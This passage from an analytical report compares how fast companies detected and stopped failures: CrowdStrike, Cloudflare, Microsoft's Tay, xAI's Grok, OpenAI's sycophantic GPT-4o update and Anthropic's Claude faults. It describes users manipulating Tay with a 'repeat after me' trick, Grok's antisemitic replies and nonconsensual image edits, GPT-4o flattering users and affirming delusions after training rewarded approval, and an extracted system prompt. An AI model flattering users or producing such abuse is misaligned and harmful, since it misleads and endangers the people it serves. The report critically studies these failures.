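Staged release also catches only faults that appear during an early stage. The sensor version with the missing value passed CrowdStrike's stages in February because no rule yet used the twenty-first field. The July file would have quickly failed the same stages, since it crashed computers soon after they received it. An update that slowly made the sensor worse at recognising attacks might pass every stage.

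Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had already started to release updates incrementally after a faulty update crashed its customers' computers in 2007. Meyers responded to questions about CrowdStrike's practice by stressing speed, saying that attackers' methods can change from minute to minute and that a customer who waits for an update goes without its protection. Waiting does leave customers exposed, but a delay of an hour or two in most updates would have to let through a great many attacks to do more harm than crashing 8.5 million computers.

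CrowdStrike has also tried to shorten recovery. It says its sensor can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help. If that works on most machines, repair time no longer depends on the number of technicians.

### Cloudflare, November 2025: a faulty file for a bot detector

Sixteen months later the internet company Cloudflare had a similar failure, and it published the times that CrowdStrike left out. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing pages along and filtering out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The traits the model uses to judge a request are listed in a "feature file". Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network because bots change their tactics quickly, which is much the same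 reason CrowdStrike gave for its channel files.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. A query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, the software that handled web traffic failed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. Cloudflare (2025) published this timeline the same day:

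| Point | Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' websites began to return errors |
| First signal | 11:31 | An automated test detected the problem |
| Recognition | Between 11:32 and 11:35 | Engineers began to investigate and opened an incident call |
| Stop | 14:30 | A correct file reached the whole network |
| Recovery | 17:06 | Engineers had restarted the last affected services |

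Cloudflare gives the onset as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its table. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30, closer to the later time. Counting from 11:28, detection took four to seven minutes and response almost three hours, for a total exposure of 182 minutes. Counting from 11:20 adds eight minutes to detection but none to response.

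Engineers spent about two of those three hours looking for the cause. They first suspected Workers KV, a data-storage service that was responding slowly because the traffic software beneath it had failed. They also suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence, adding to that suspicion.

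The recoveries happened because Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, and only some of its database servers had them. Every five minutes the query produced a bad file if it ran on a server with the new permissions and a good one if it didn't, and either file then went to the whole network. The gradual change therefore gave customers little protection, and it misled the engineers. Staging has to apply to the step that reaches users, which here was distributing the file.

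At about 13:05 the engineers reduced the harm by routing Workers KV and a login service around the failing software. Like Knight's staff in 2012, they were diagnosing the failure while it was still happening. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new copies at 14:24, tested an old one, and had it running everywhere by 14:30. Ending the failure took 53 minutes once they knew the cause.

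Cloudflare recovered fully 338 minutes after the problem began at 11:28, less than twice the exposure time. CrowdStrike's recovery took about 200 times as long as its exposure, mainly because its customers had to find millions of computers in offices, airports and hospitals, while Cloudflare's engineers could send a good file to their own servers and restart the software remotely. Cloudflare's recovery also had a setback between 14:40 and 15:30, when people trying to log in again overloaded its control panel.

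Cloudflare listed four remedies, including stricter checks on its own files and more switches for turning off individual features across the network, but staged release of the feature file was not one of them. A switch for the bot detector could have shortened the 53 minutes, but the engineers would not have known to use it during the first two hours.

For customers still on an older version of the traffic software, the failure was a behavioural regression. Their websites returned no errors, but the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Cloudflare did not say when anyone first noticed those scores.

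## Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025: chatbots withdrawn after about 16 hours

A chatbot can post abuse while its servers work normally, so somebody has to read the posts to detect the problem. By contrast, an automated test caught Cloudflare's fault within about three minutes because web pages had stopped loading. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after about 16 hours. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a faulty change to its chatbot Grok running for about 16 hours. Both bots posted on a public social network, where strangers could see the harm as soon as staff could.

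### How users drew abuse from Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The bot, intended for people aged 18 to 24, imitated a 19-year-old American woman and was designed to learn from its conversations. Microsoft already ran a similar bot in China, Xiaoice, which had 40 million users. *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) reports that Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that built Tay, predicted beforehand that it would "offend somebody".

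The simplest way to make Tay post abuse was the "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted whatever a user wrote after that phrase. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who first tried to get an antisemitic remark through ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues, so the user switched to the game. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler.

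Tay produced some offensive posts without such a trick. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Tay, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

Observers disagreed about whether Tay had learned to be abusive. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay had absorbed its users' hate speech and begun to reproduce it unprompted. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) at first agreed. Its author then searched Tay's posts and the message boards, found no sign that Tay had reused the dictated text in later conversations, and concluded that most of the worst posts came from a command the developers had forgotten to remove. However, the author had no access to Tay's code, and the Gervais answer did not come from the command.

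The disagreement matters for the timing because Microsoft's remedies depended on the cause. Staff could have disabled a single command and left the bot running if that command caused most of the harm, but they had to withdraw Tay if it had learned from the abuse.

### What the times for Tay leave out

| Point | Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 23 March, between about 14:00 and 19:55 | Users of the message board 4chan began to draw abusive posts from Tay |
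| First signal | Same period | Users published screenshots of the posts |
| Recognition | Unpublished | Microsoft staff understood what was happening |
| Stop | 24 March, shortly after midnight | Tay sent its last post |
| Recovery | From 24 March at the latest, in part | Staff deleted most of the offensive posts |

The 16-hour figure is the time Tay spent online, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, so it includes the hours before anything went wrong. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, puts the first post at 8:14 am without naming a time zone. It was probably New York time, because Global News' *Microsoft's artificial intelligence bot 'Tay' shut down* reports that Tay went silent just after midnight there, about 16 hours later.

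The time when the failure began is less certain. According to Know Your Meme, someone told 4chan's users about Tay at around 14:00, and they began posting screenshots of their conversations with it almost immediately. Exploring Possibility Space argues that these early attempts did little damage, and that the serious abuse began when a user discovered "repeat after me" at about 16:50 and another posted instructions five minutes later. The blog's times appear to be Pacific, which would make them 19:50 and 19:55 in New York. Depending on which account is right, the exposure lasted about ten hours or a little over four.

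By the next day Tay's account had sent more than 96,000 posts, according to Hernandez (2016), in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*. Over 16 hours, that is

$$\frac{96{,}000}{16 \times 60} = 100\ \text{posts per minute}.$$

An employee who read one post every three seconds without a break would have seen a fifth of Tay's posts, so staff had to rely on samples, automatic filters or complaints. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters, including some for vulgarity.

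Microsoft never published the time its staff recognized the problem. A spokesperson told Hernandez that the company had become aware of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay "within the first 24 hours of coming online". Tay was online for only 16 of those hours, so the statement would be true whether staff noticed in the middle of the afternoon or the next morning, after the last post. Microsoft therefore took at most about ten hours to stop the bot once it knew, and may have taken a few minutes.

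A few clues suggest that some staff knew about the problem well before midnight. Know Your Meme reports that Microsoft was deleting racist posts and changing the bot's behaviour during the day. The Washington Post noticed that after users had spent some time trying to make Tay support Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, the bot began to answer questions about it with nearly identical condemnations. At least one of these answers dates from 23 March. If staff wrote them that day, they tried to mitigate the problem before shutting the bot down. But Exploring Possibility Space interpreted the same answers as a rule that Microsoft had built in before the launch, and a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database says the clean-up began on the morning of 24 March.

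There is also some evidence that Microsoft recognized the failure only after Tay had stopped posting. Fast Co.Design wrote that Cheng "woke up to discover" that the bot had gone wrong. Tay's last post went out at about 9 pm at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, so Cheng would have learned of the trouble after it was over. Colleagues may have acted without waking Cheng, who headed the lab. Or the sign-off, which told users "humans need sleep now", may have been a routine goodnight, and Microsoft may have decided only later to keep the bot offline. In that case recognition came after the stop, and there was no response time to measure. But the magazine may just have been telling the story vividly, and most reports at the time treated the last post as a shutdown.

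### Tay's accidental return

Tay came back a week later, shortly after midnight Pacific time on 30 March. The Loop's *Microsoft's troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016) reports that Tay sent over 4,200 posts in 15 minutes. In most of them, it told other users, "You are too fast, please take a rest". Business Insider guessed in *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* that Tay was replying to its own posts, each of which set off another.

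Microsoft told Business Insider that it had activated Tay by accident during testing, though The Loop carried a theory that someone had hacked the account. It is unclear who ended the episode. The Loop wrote that the account was locked after someone flagged it as hacked, which suggests that Twitter locked it, but HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* credits Microsoft.

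Tay's second exposure lasted 15 minutes, compared with at least four hours the week before. The second failure was much easier to notice because the posts filled followers' feeds with the same sentence, and staff were presumably working on the bot at the time. They also had little to decide, since Tay was supposed to be off.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions in a private chat and also replies in public on X, formerly Twitter, when a user mentions its account. On 8 July 2025, its public replies praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called the bot "MechaHitler". xAI apologized on 12 July in a series of posts explaining what had happened.

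According to the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a change to code "upstream" of the bot went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. This code runs before the language model and affects what it receives. The change restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that these instructions led Grok to draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The change was active for 16 hours, so xAI stopped the public replies at about 3 pm on 8 July. The private chat stayed available.

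xAI said that its staff saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. Taking "morning" to mean 6 am to noon, the two intervals in hours are

$$7 \le D \le 13, \qquad 3 \le R \le 9, \qquad D + R = 16.$$

Even if staff noticed just before noon, Grok kept replying for another three hours. Most of the time before detection fell at night in California. An operator who releases a change at 11 pm needs either a night shift or an automatic check on what the bot writes. The 16 hours are an upper limit on the exposure, because the first abusive reply may have come some time after the change.

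xAI described its search for the cause as a series of ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. Here the parts were lines of the instructions. If Grok stops producing abuse when engineers delete a line, and starts again when they put it back, that line is at least partly responsible. xAI blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Together they could explain why a bot would answer an extremist in kind.

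The account does not give the times of these tests, so it is unclear whether they delayed the stop. xAI ended the harm by switching off the public replies, which required no diagnosis, so it did not need to wait for the tests.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

xAI said the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok, as Lawler reported. Musk wrote something different on the day of the apology. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by changing Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two statements can be reconciled if the model already had a tendency that the old instructions brought out. But then the model was part of the cause.

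The historian Angus Johnston disputed the claim that Grok had merely echoed its users. He pointed to a widely shared exchange in which Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no bigoted post before it, and persisted when several users argued against it. One exchange cannot rule out xAI's explanation, since instructions to be blunt might produce such a reply without any extremist post to copy. But it is evidence against Musk's first explanation, given on 9 July, that the bot was simply too eager to please.

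These doubts also make the start time uncertain. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was significantly improved and that users would notice the difference. If that earlier update had already made the bot more abusive, the failure began up to three days before the change that xAI blamed, and most of the extra time would count as detection time. Nothing published settles the question, and only xAI's own logs could. The stop time is more certain, because anyone on X could see when the replies ended.

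### Nine years apart

Tay and Grok are each known for a 16-hour failure, but Tay's 16 hours are counted from its launch and Grok's from the faulty change. Users were exposed to Tay's failure for between about four and ten hours, and to Grok's for up to 16. Both operators therefore took hours to stop posts that any user could see, and Microsoft may well have been faster.

The publicity should have made detection easy. Within hours of learning about Tay, 4chan users were publishing screenshots of its replies and instructions for getting more, whereas Knight's early warnings had stayed inside the firm. An employee of Microsoft or xAI could see the failure by looking at the bot's account. The harm was also obvious, unlike the flattery of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI took five days to withdraw in the spring of 2025.

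Publicity also makes the harm harder to undo, though. Microsoft deleted most of Tay's offensive posts, but newspapers had already published screenshots. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, shared a screenshot of the post overnight.

These two cases are not enough to conclude that operators made no progress in nine years. They involve different companies, and both are on record because they went badly. Far more people were using chatbots by 2025, so even if the typical response had become several times faster, one company could still have taken this long. The two cases do show that in 2025 a large developer could still leave an openly abusive bot running for most of a day, even though Tay had made the danger well known.

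xAI's published explanation was more specific than Microsoft's. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized two days after Tay's launch for a "critical oversight" but did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. xAI gave a start time, a duration and a cause within four days of the stop, which is enough detail for others to check its account and dispute it.

### Grok's image edits, December 2025 to January 2026

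Less than six months later, Grok began to undress people. On 24 December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image on the platform with Grok, without the permission of the person who had posted it. Users began asking for women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok published the results as replies. The main dates come from a timeline by Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images of Women*:

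| Date | Days since the launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December | 0 | Musk announced the editing feature |
| 28–31 December | 4–7 | Requests to undress women and girls spread widely |
| 2 January | 9 | Musk responded with a laughing emoji; India's government demanded action |
| 3 January | 10 | Musk warned users against making illegal content with Grok |
| 8 or 9 January | 15 or 16 | X limited the feature to paying users |
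| 14 January | 21 | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 15 January | 22 | Reporters could still make nude images with Grok's app and website |

People first complained publicly about the feature in the last week of December. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, describes a "deluge" of complaints after the edit button appeared. According to the encyclopedia article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, Grok first removed women's clothes from photographs in May 2025, seven months before X made such edits easier.

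Musk knew by 3 January at the latest that Grok could make illegal content, because that day he threatened people who used it to do so. Grok's account had posted on 2 January that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent. News organizations widely reported this as an admission, but it is weak evidence of what staff knew, because the chatbot writes most of that account's posts. On 5 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, said it had urgently contacted X and xAI about the images.

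Detection took at most ten days from the feature's launch. After the problem was recognized, X took at least five more days to restrict the feature and at least 11 to announce a block on the edits. The first restriction was also weak, because it only limited who could use Grok to undress people in images. Paying users still could, and Dupré notes that the website still produced graphic sexual images for free.

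The block of 14 January may not have ended the harm either. It covered Grok's account on X, and a further limit applied to generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The Washington Times (2026) wrote the next day that multiple reports suggested the block was not yet working. The app and website also still produced nude images of real people, so the exposure had lasted at least 22 days by 15 January.

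Most of the 11 days probably went on deciding to stop the feature rather than on carrying out the decision, because X could have switched off image editing while engineers built a filter. It had stopped Grok's public replies in July within hours of noticing the problem, and on 8 or 9 January it removed image editing for everyone who did not pay. Some of the delay may have been technical, since it takes time to build a filter that can tell a request to undress a stranger from a harmless edit and that users can't easily trick. How the time was divided is an inference, because neither company has published the date on which anyone ordered a stop.

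Switching off the feature would also have stopped users from making harmless edits, only days after Musk had promoted it. Outside pressure also seems to have influenced the decision. By 11 January Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked access, and Channels Television's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that the new limits came after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The sequence does not prove that governments forced the change, but by then X had known about the images for well over a week without blocking them.

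The researcher Genevieve Oh, whose figures Dupré cites, counted about 6,700 Grok images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, or about 160,000 in total. If that rate was typical of the five days between Musk's warning and the first restriction, users made about 800,000 such images while the company knew what its chatbot was doing and left the feature open to everyone.

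## GPT-4o, 2025: five days from rollout to full rollback

OpenAI took about three days to understand that an April 2025 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, then acted within hours. X, by contrast, left Grok's image editing open for days after it knew what users were doing with it. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them instead of being honest. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes a Stanford paper's description of models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement".

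The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. When a user jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that another user asked in deliberately misspelled English how clever he was, and ChatGPT put his IQ at 130 to 145. Other answers were more dangerous. When a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

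Undeserved praise is harder to spot than Grok's abuse, because some praise is deserved and most of the conversations with GPT-4o were private.

### How several changes added up to flattery

OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect what the model learns.

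The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores higher when

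$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad\text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With one new signal carrying a fifth of the weight, the honest answer would still score higher. With two such signals, both favouring flattery to the same degree, their combined weight would be two-fifths and the flattering answer would score higher. Engineers who tested each signal separately would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

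*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports a similar explanation from employees, who said that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

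### From Thursday to Tuesday

| Point | Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Before 24 April | Expert testers said the new model felt slightly off |
| Onset | Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday |
| Recognition | Sunday 27 April at the latest | Staff concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably |
| Mitigation | Late on Sunday night | OpenAI changed the system prompt |
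| Stop | Tuesday 29 April | The previous version was back in use for everyone |
| Recovery | No date | Users had already read the bad advice, and some may have acted on it |

OpenAI gives days, not clock times, so the intervals are approximate. In days,

$$D \approx 3, \qquad R \approx 2, \qquad E \approx 5.$$

Most users had the update for less than five days, because OpenAI released and withdrew it gradually. If each process took about a day and moved at a steady rate, the average user had the update for four days, receiving it half a day after the first user and losing it half a day before the last. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the whole episode at about 3.5 days. He doesn't explain the figure, but it is consistent with the time from Friday's announcement to the start of the rollback.

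The date OpenAI recognized the problem is disputable. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced the update on Friday, and within ten minutes a user complained that the model had been "yes-man like", according to Briefly's *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*. Altman agreed and said he would fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on Saturday that Altman thought the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. If Friday's reply counts as recognition, detection took about one day and the response about four.

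Sunday is the better date, though. On Friday Altman agreed that the model had an annoying habit, but that doesn't show he understood that the update had to be withdrawn. The user had also complained about how the model felt "lately", so the complaint may have concerned an earlier version. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it decided by Sunday to withdraw the update. Friday's exchange does show that the warning reached OpenAI's chief executive two days before the company acted on it.

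Their report also lets readers separate the decision from its execution, unlike the accounts of Knight and xAI. OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of recognizing the problem, and had decided on a full rollback by then or soon afterwards. Carrying out that decision therefore took up almost all of the two-day response. The rollback began on Monday night, by Briefly's account, and took around 24 hours. Most of the remaining time was the day before it began, and OpenAI has not explained that gap. Staff met in a "war room" on Monday to find out what had gone wrong, but it is unclear from published accounts whether OpenAI held off the rollback until they had an answer.

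### Why the prompt took hours and the model took a day

Engineers could change the system prompt without replacing the model. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared copies of the prompt that a user had extracted from ChatGPT before and after OpenAI changed it. In the new copy, instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe".

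OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin at first blamed the old prompt for the flattery and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's line about the user's vibe was not the cause. So the company reduced the harm before it had identified the real cause, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they routed services around their failing software.

It is unclear how much the new prompt helped. OpenAI wrote that it was meant to mitigate much of the harm, but published no measurements from Monday, when the faulty model was running with the new prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that instructions cannot undo behavior that training has put into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly supports this view, stating that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than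 further training does.

Replacing the model meant changing those weights for a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's only explanation for the 24 hours is that it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback probably took that long because a large model runs on many machines. Engineers have to load the old weights onto some of them while the others keep answering users, check that the changed machines work, and then move on to the next group. OpenAI switched free users first, overnight, and paying users during Tuesday. Cloudflare could put a correct file on its whole network in six minutes, but it was replacing only a short list of traits.

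The 24 hours are therefore how long a careful replacement took with the service running and a mitigation already in place. OpenAI could presumably have taken ChatGPT offline much sooner if the model's behavior had been more harmful than flattery. A rushed replacement might have interrupted the service for millions of users to spare them a few hours of flattery, so the slower method was probably right in this case.

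The rollback may also have restored a milder form of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman said the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include that version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But in its own tests in August 2025, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, nearly three times the 0.052 scored by the version of GPT-5 that replaced it. If the failure began with the March update and ended when GPT-5 became the default, ChatGPT was too eager to agree for more than four months. The five days cover only the time OpenAI took to withdraw one bad update.

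For the same reason, nobody can attribute the most serious harm to those five days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died, but the cases were not limited to the last week of April.

### Warnings that the metrics overruled

OpenAI had reasons to worry before 24 April. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange e-mails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked staff to look into it. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) describes about ten days of public complaints about growing flattery, which became much more frequent after the update. The early signs concerned older versions of the model, so they are weak evidence about the new one.

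Before each release, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

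OpenAI had three other kinds of evidence, and all of them seemed reassuring:

- Offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day.
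- The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It measured what users liked, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn those same ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well in the test. OpenAI did follow the lesson of CrowdStrike's 2024 failure, which was to release an update to a small group first. The fault was already present in that limited release, but the company was measuring users' approval.

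At OpenAI, the people who needed to hear the warning heard it and discussed it, but they launched anyway because the metrics looked better. Faster monitoring would not have changed that decision. Knight's staff, by contrast, generally did not read the e-mails that might have warned them in 2012.

### Was the launch avoidable?

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that sycophancy was one of the most likely ways for the model to fail and not especially hard to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for it and overruled the experts who had noticed a problem. Mowshowitz would let those experts block any model that feels wrong to them until someone convinces them otherwise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also criticized the lack of a test. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

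Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, is more forgiving and thinks OpenAI handled the response very well. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to weigh before the release, nearly all of them good. Models that feel slightly strange are common, and researchers learn to trust what they can measure. The Star noted that Altman acknowledged the complaint on a Friday and that the company shipped a first fix by Sunday.

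These views are compatible because they mostly concern different decisions. OpenAI could have been careless in releasing the update on Thursday and still have responded quickly on Sunday. It was quicker than Anthropic, which later that year needed weeks to find the causes of degraded answers from its Claude models.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers. John Allspaw's warning about hindsight in the Knight case also applies here, because everyone now knows the testers were right. OpenAI has not published how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they objected to half of all releases, a veto would have blocked many good updates. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler raises a similar doubt about his own preferred remedy, asking what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

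Still, delaying the update would have done little harm. ChatGPT's users already had a working model, whereas CrowdStrike's customers can be left open to a new attack when an update is late. OpenAI could have spent another week finding out why the new model felt wrong. Its failure to test for sycophancy is harder to excuse than its decision to overrule its testers, because it had already written that its models should not be sycophantic.

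### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further tests added that October, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

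If a company trains a model on its own sycophancy score, that score should improve, so outside evidence is more convincing. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two independent studies that found later models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. Users still disagree about how much has changed. In a small informal test in 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* found that ChatGPT shifted its opening position somewhat towards whichever opinion the user had just given, though it qualified its answer both times.

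OpenAI also began to describe small changes more fully. In March 2026, for instance, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of answers. It is harder to tell whether the company has ever blocked a launch because of a model's behaviour, since a blocked launch is usually not made public.

Three later faults give some idea of whether OpenAI now catches problems sooner:

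| Fault | Began | Ended | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update to the model o4-mini produced more flagged content | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | Rollback under way on 6 June | Under a week, until the rollback | Automated monitoring |
| GPT-5.2 spent less time thinking than users had selected | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 days | Not published |
| ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often | November 2025 or earlier | Mid-March 2026, in part | About four months | Complaints from users and staff |

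The o4-mini case is the most encouraging, because a program detected the change in the model's answers and OpenAI did not have to wait for a public outcry. But "less than a week" could mean two days or six, so it may not have been faster than the GPT-4o rollback. The GPT-5.2 fault occurred when OpenAI accidentally changed a setting while deliberately shortening other thinking times. OpenAI had promised to announce subtle changes, but the release notes have no entry for any of this until February.

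A training mistake like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery later led OpenAI's models to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality had also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and that the habit spread to users who had never chosen that personality. After complaints in November 2025 about the model's overfamiliar manner, staff found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. They did not think this alarming, and traced the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 in March. Because the habit was not urgent to fix, the four months are a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat a harmful one, but they show how long a side effect of training can persist after staff notice it when each instance looks harmless.

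By then OpenAI had already begun training the next model, GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI added an instruction for the model to avoid them. This time the company acted on what its testers had noticed, though adding an instruction was much easier than postponing a launch would have been.

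## Claude, 2025: weeks of degraded answers before the causes were found

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had become worse. At least some of them were right, but Anthropic did not recognize the problem until late in the month, whereas OpenAI had recognized GPT-4o's flattery in about three days. Engineers eventually traced the problem to three separate faults in the software that runs Claude on Anthropic's servers, not to any change in the model itself.

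### Misrouted requests and wrong words

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how each fault worked. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offers it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The answers are supposed to be equally good whichever chip or service is used.

The earliest fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle texts of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers despite being short, and the answers suffered. Anthropic has not explained why servers set up for long texts did badly with short ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally misdirected many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one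 hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing.

Then on 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that used Google chips. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error might appear in a program.

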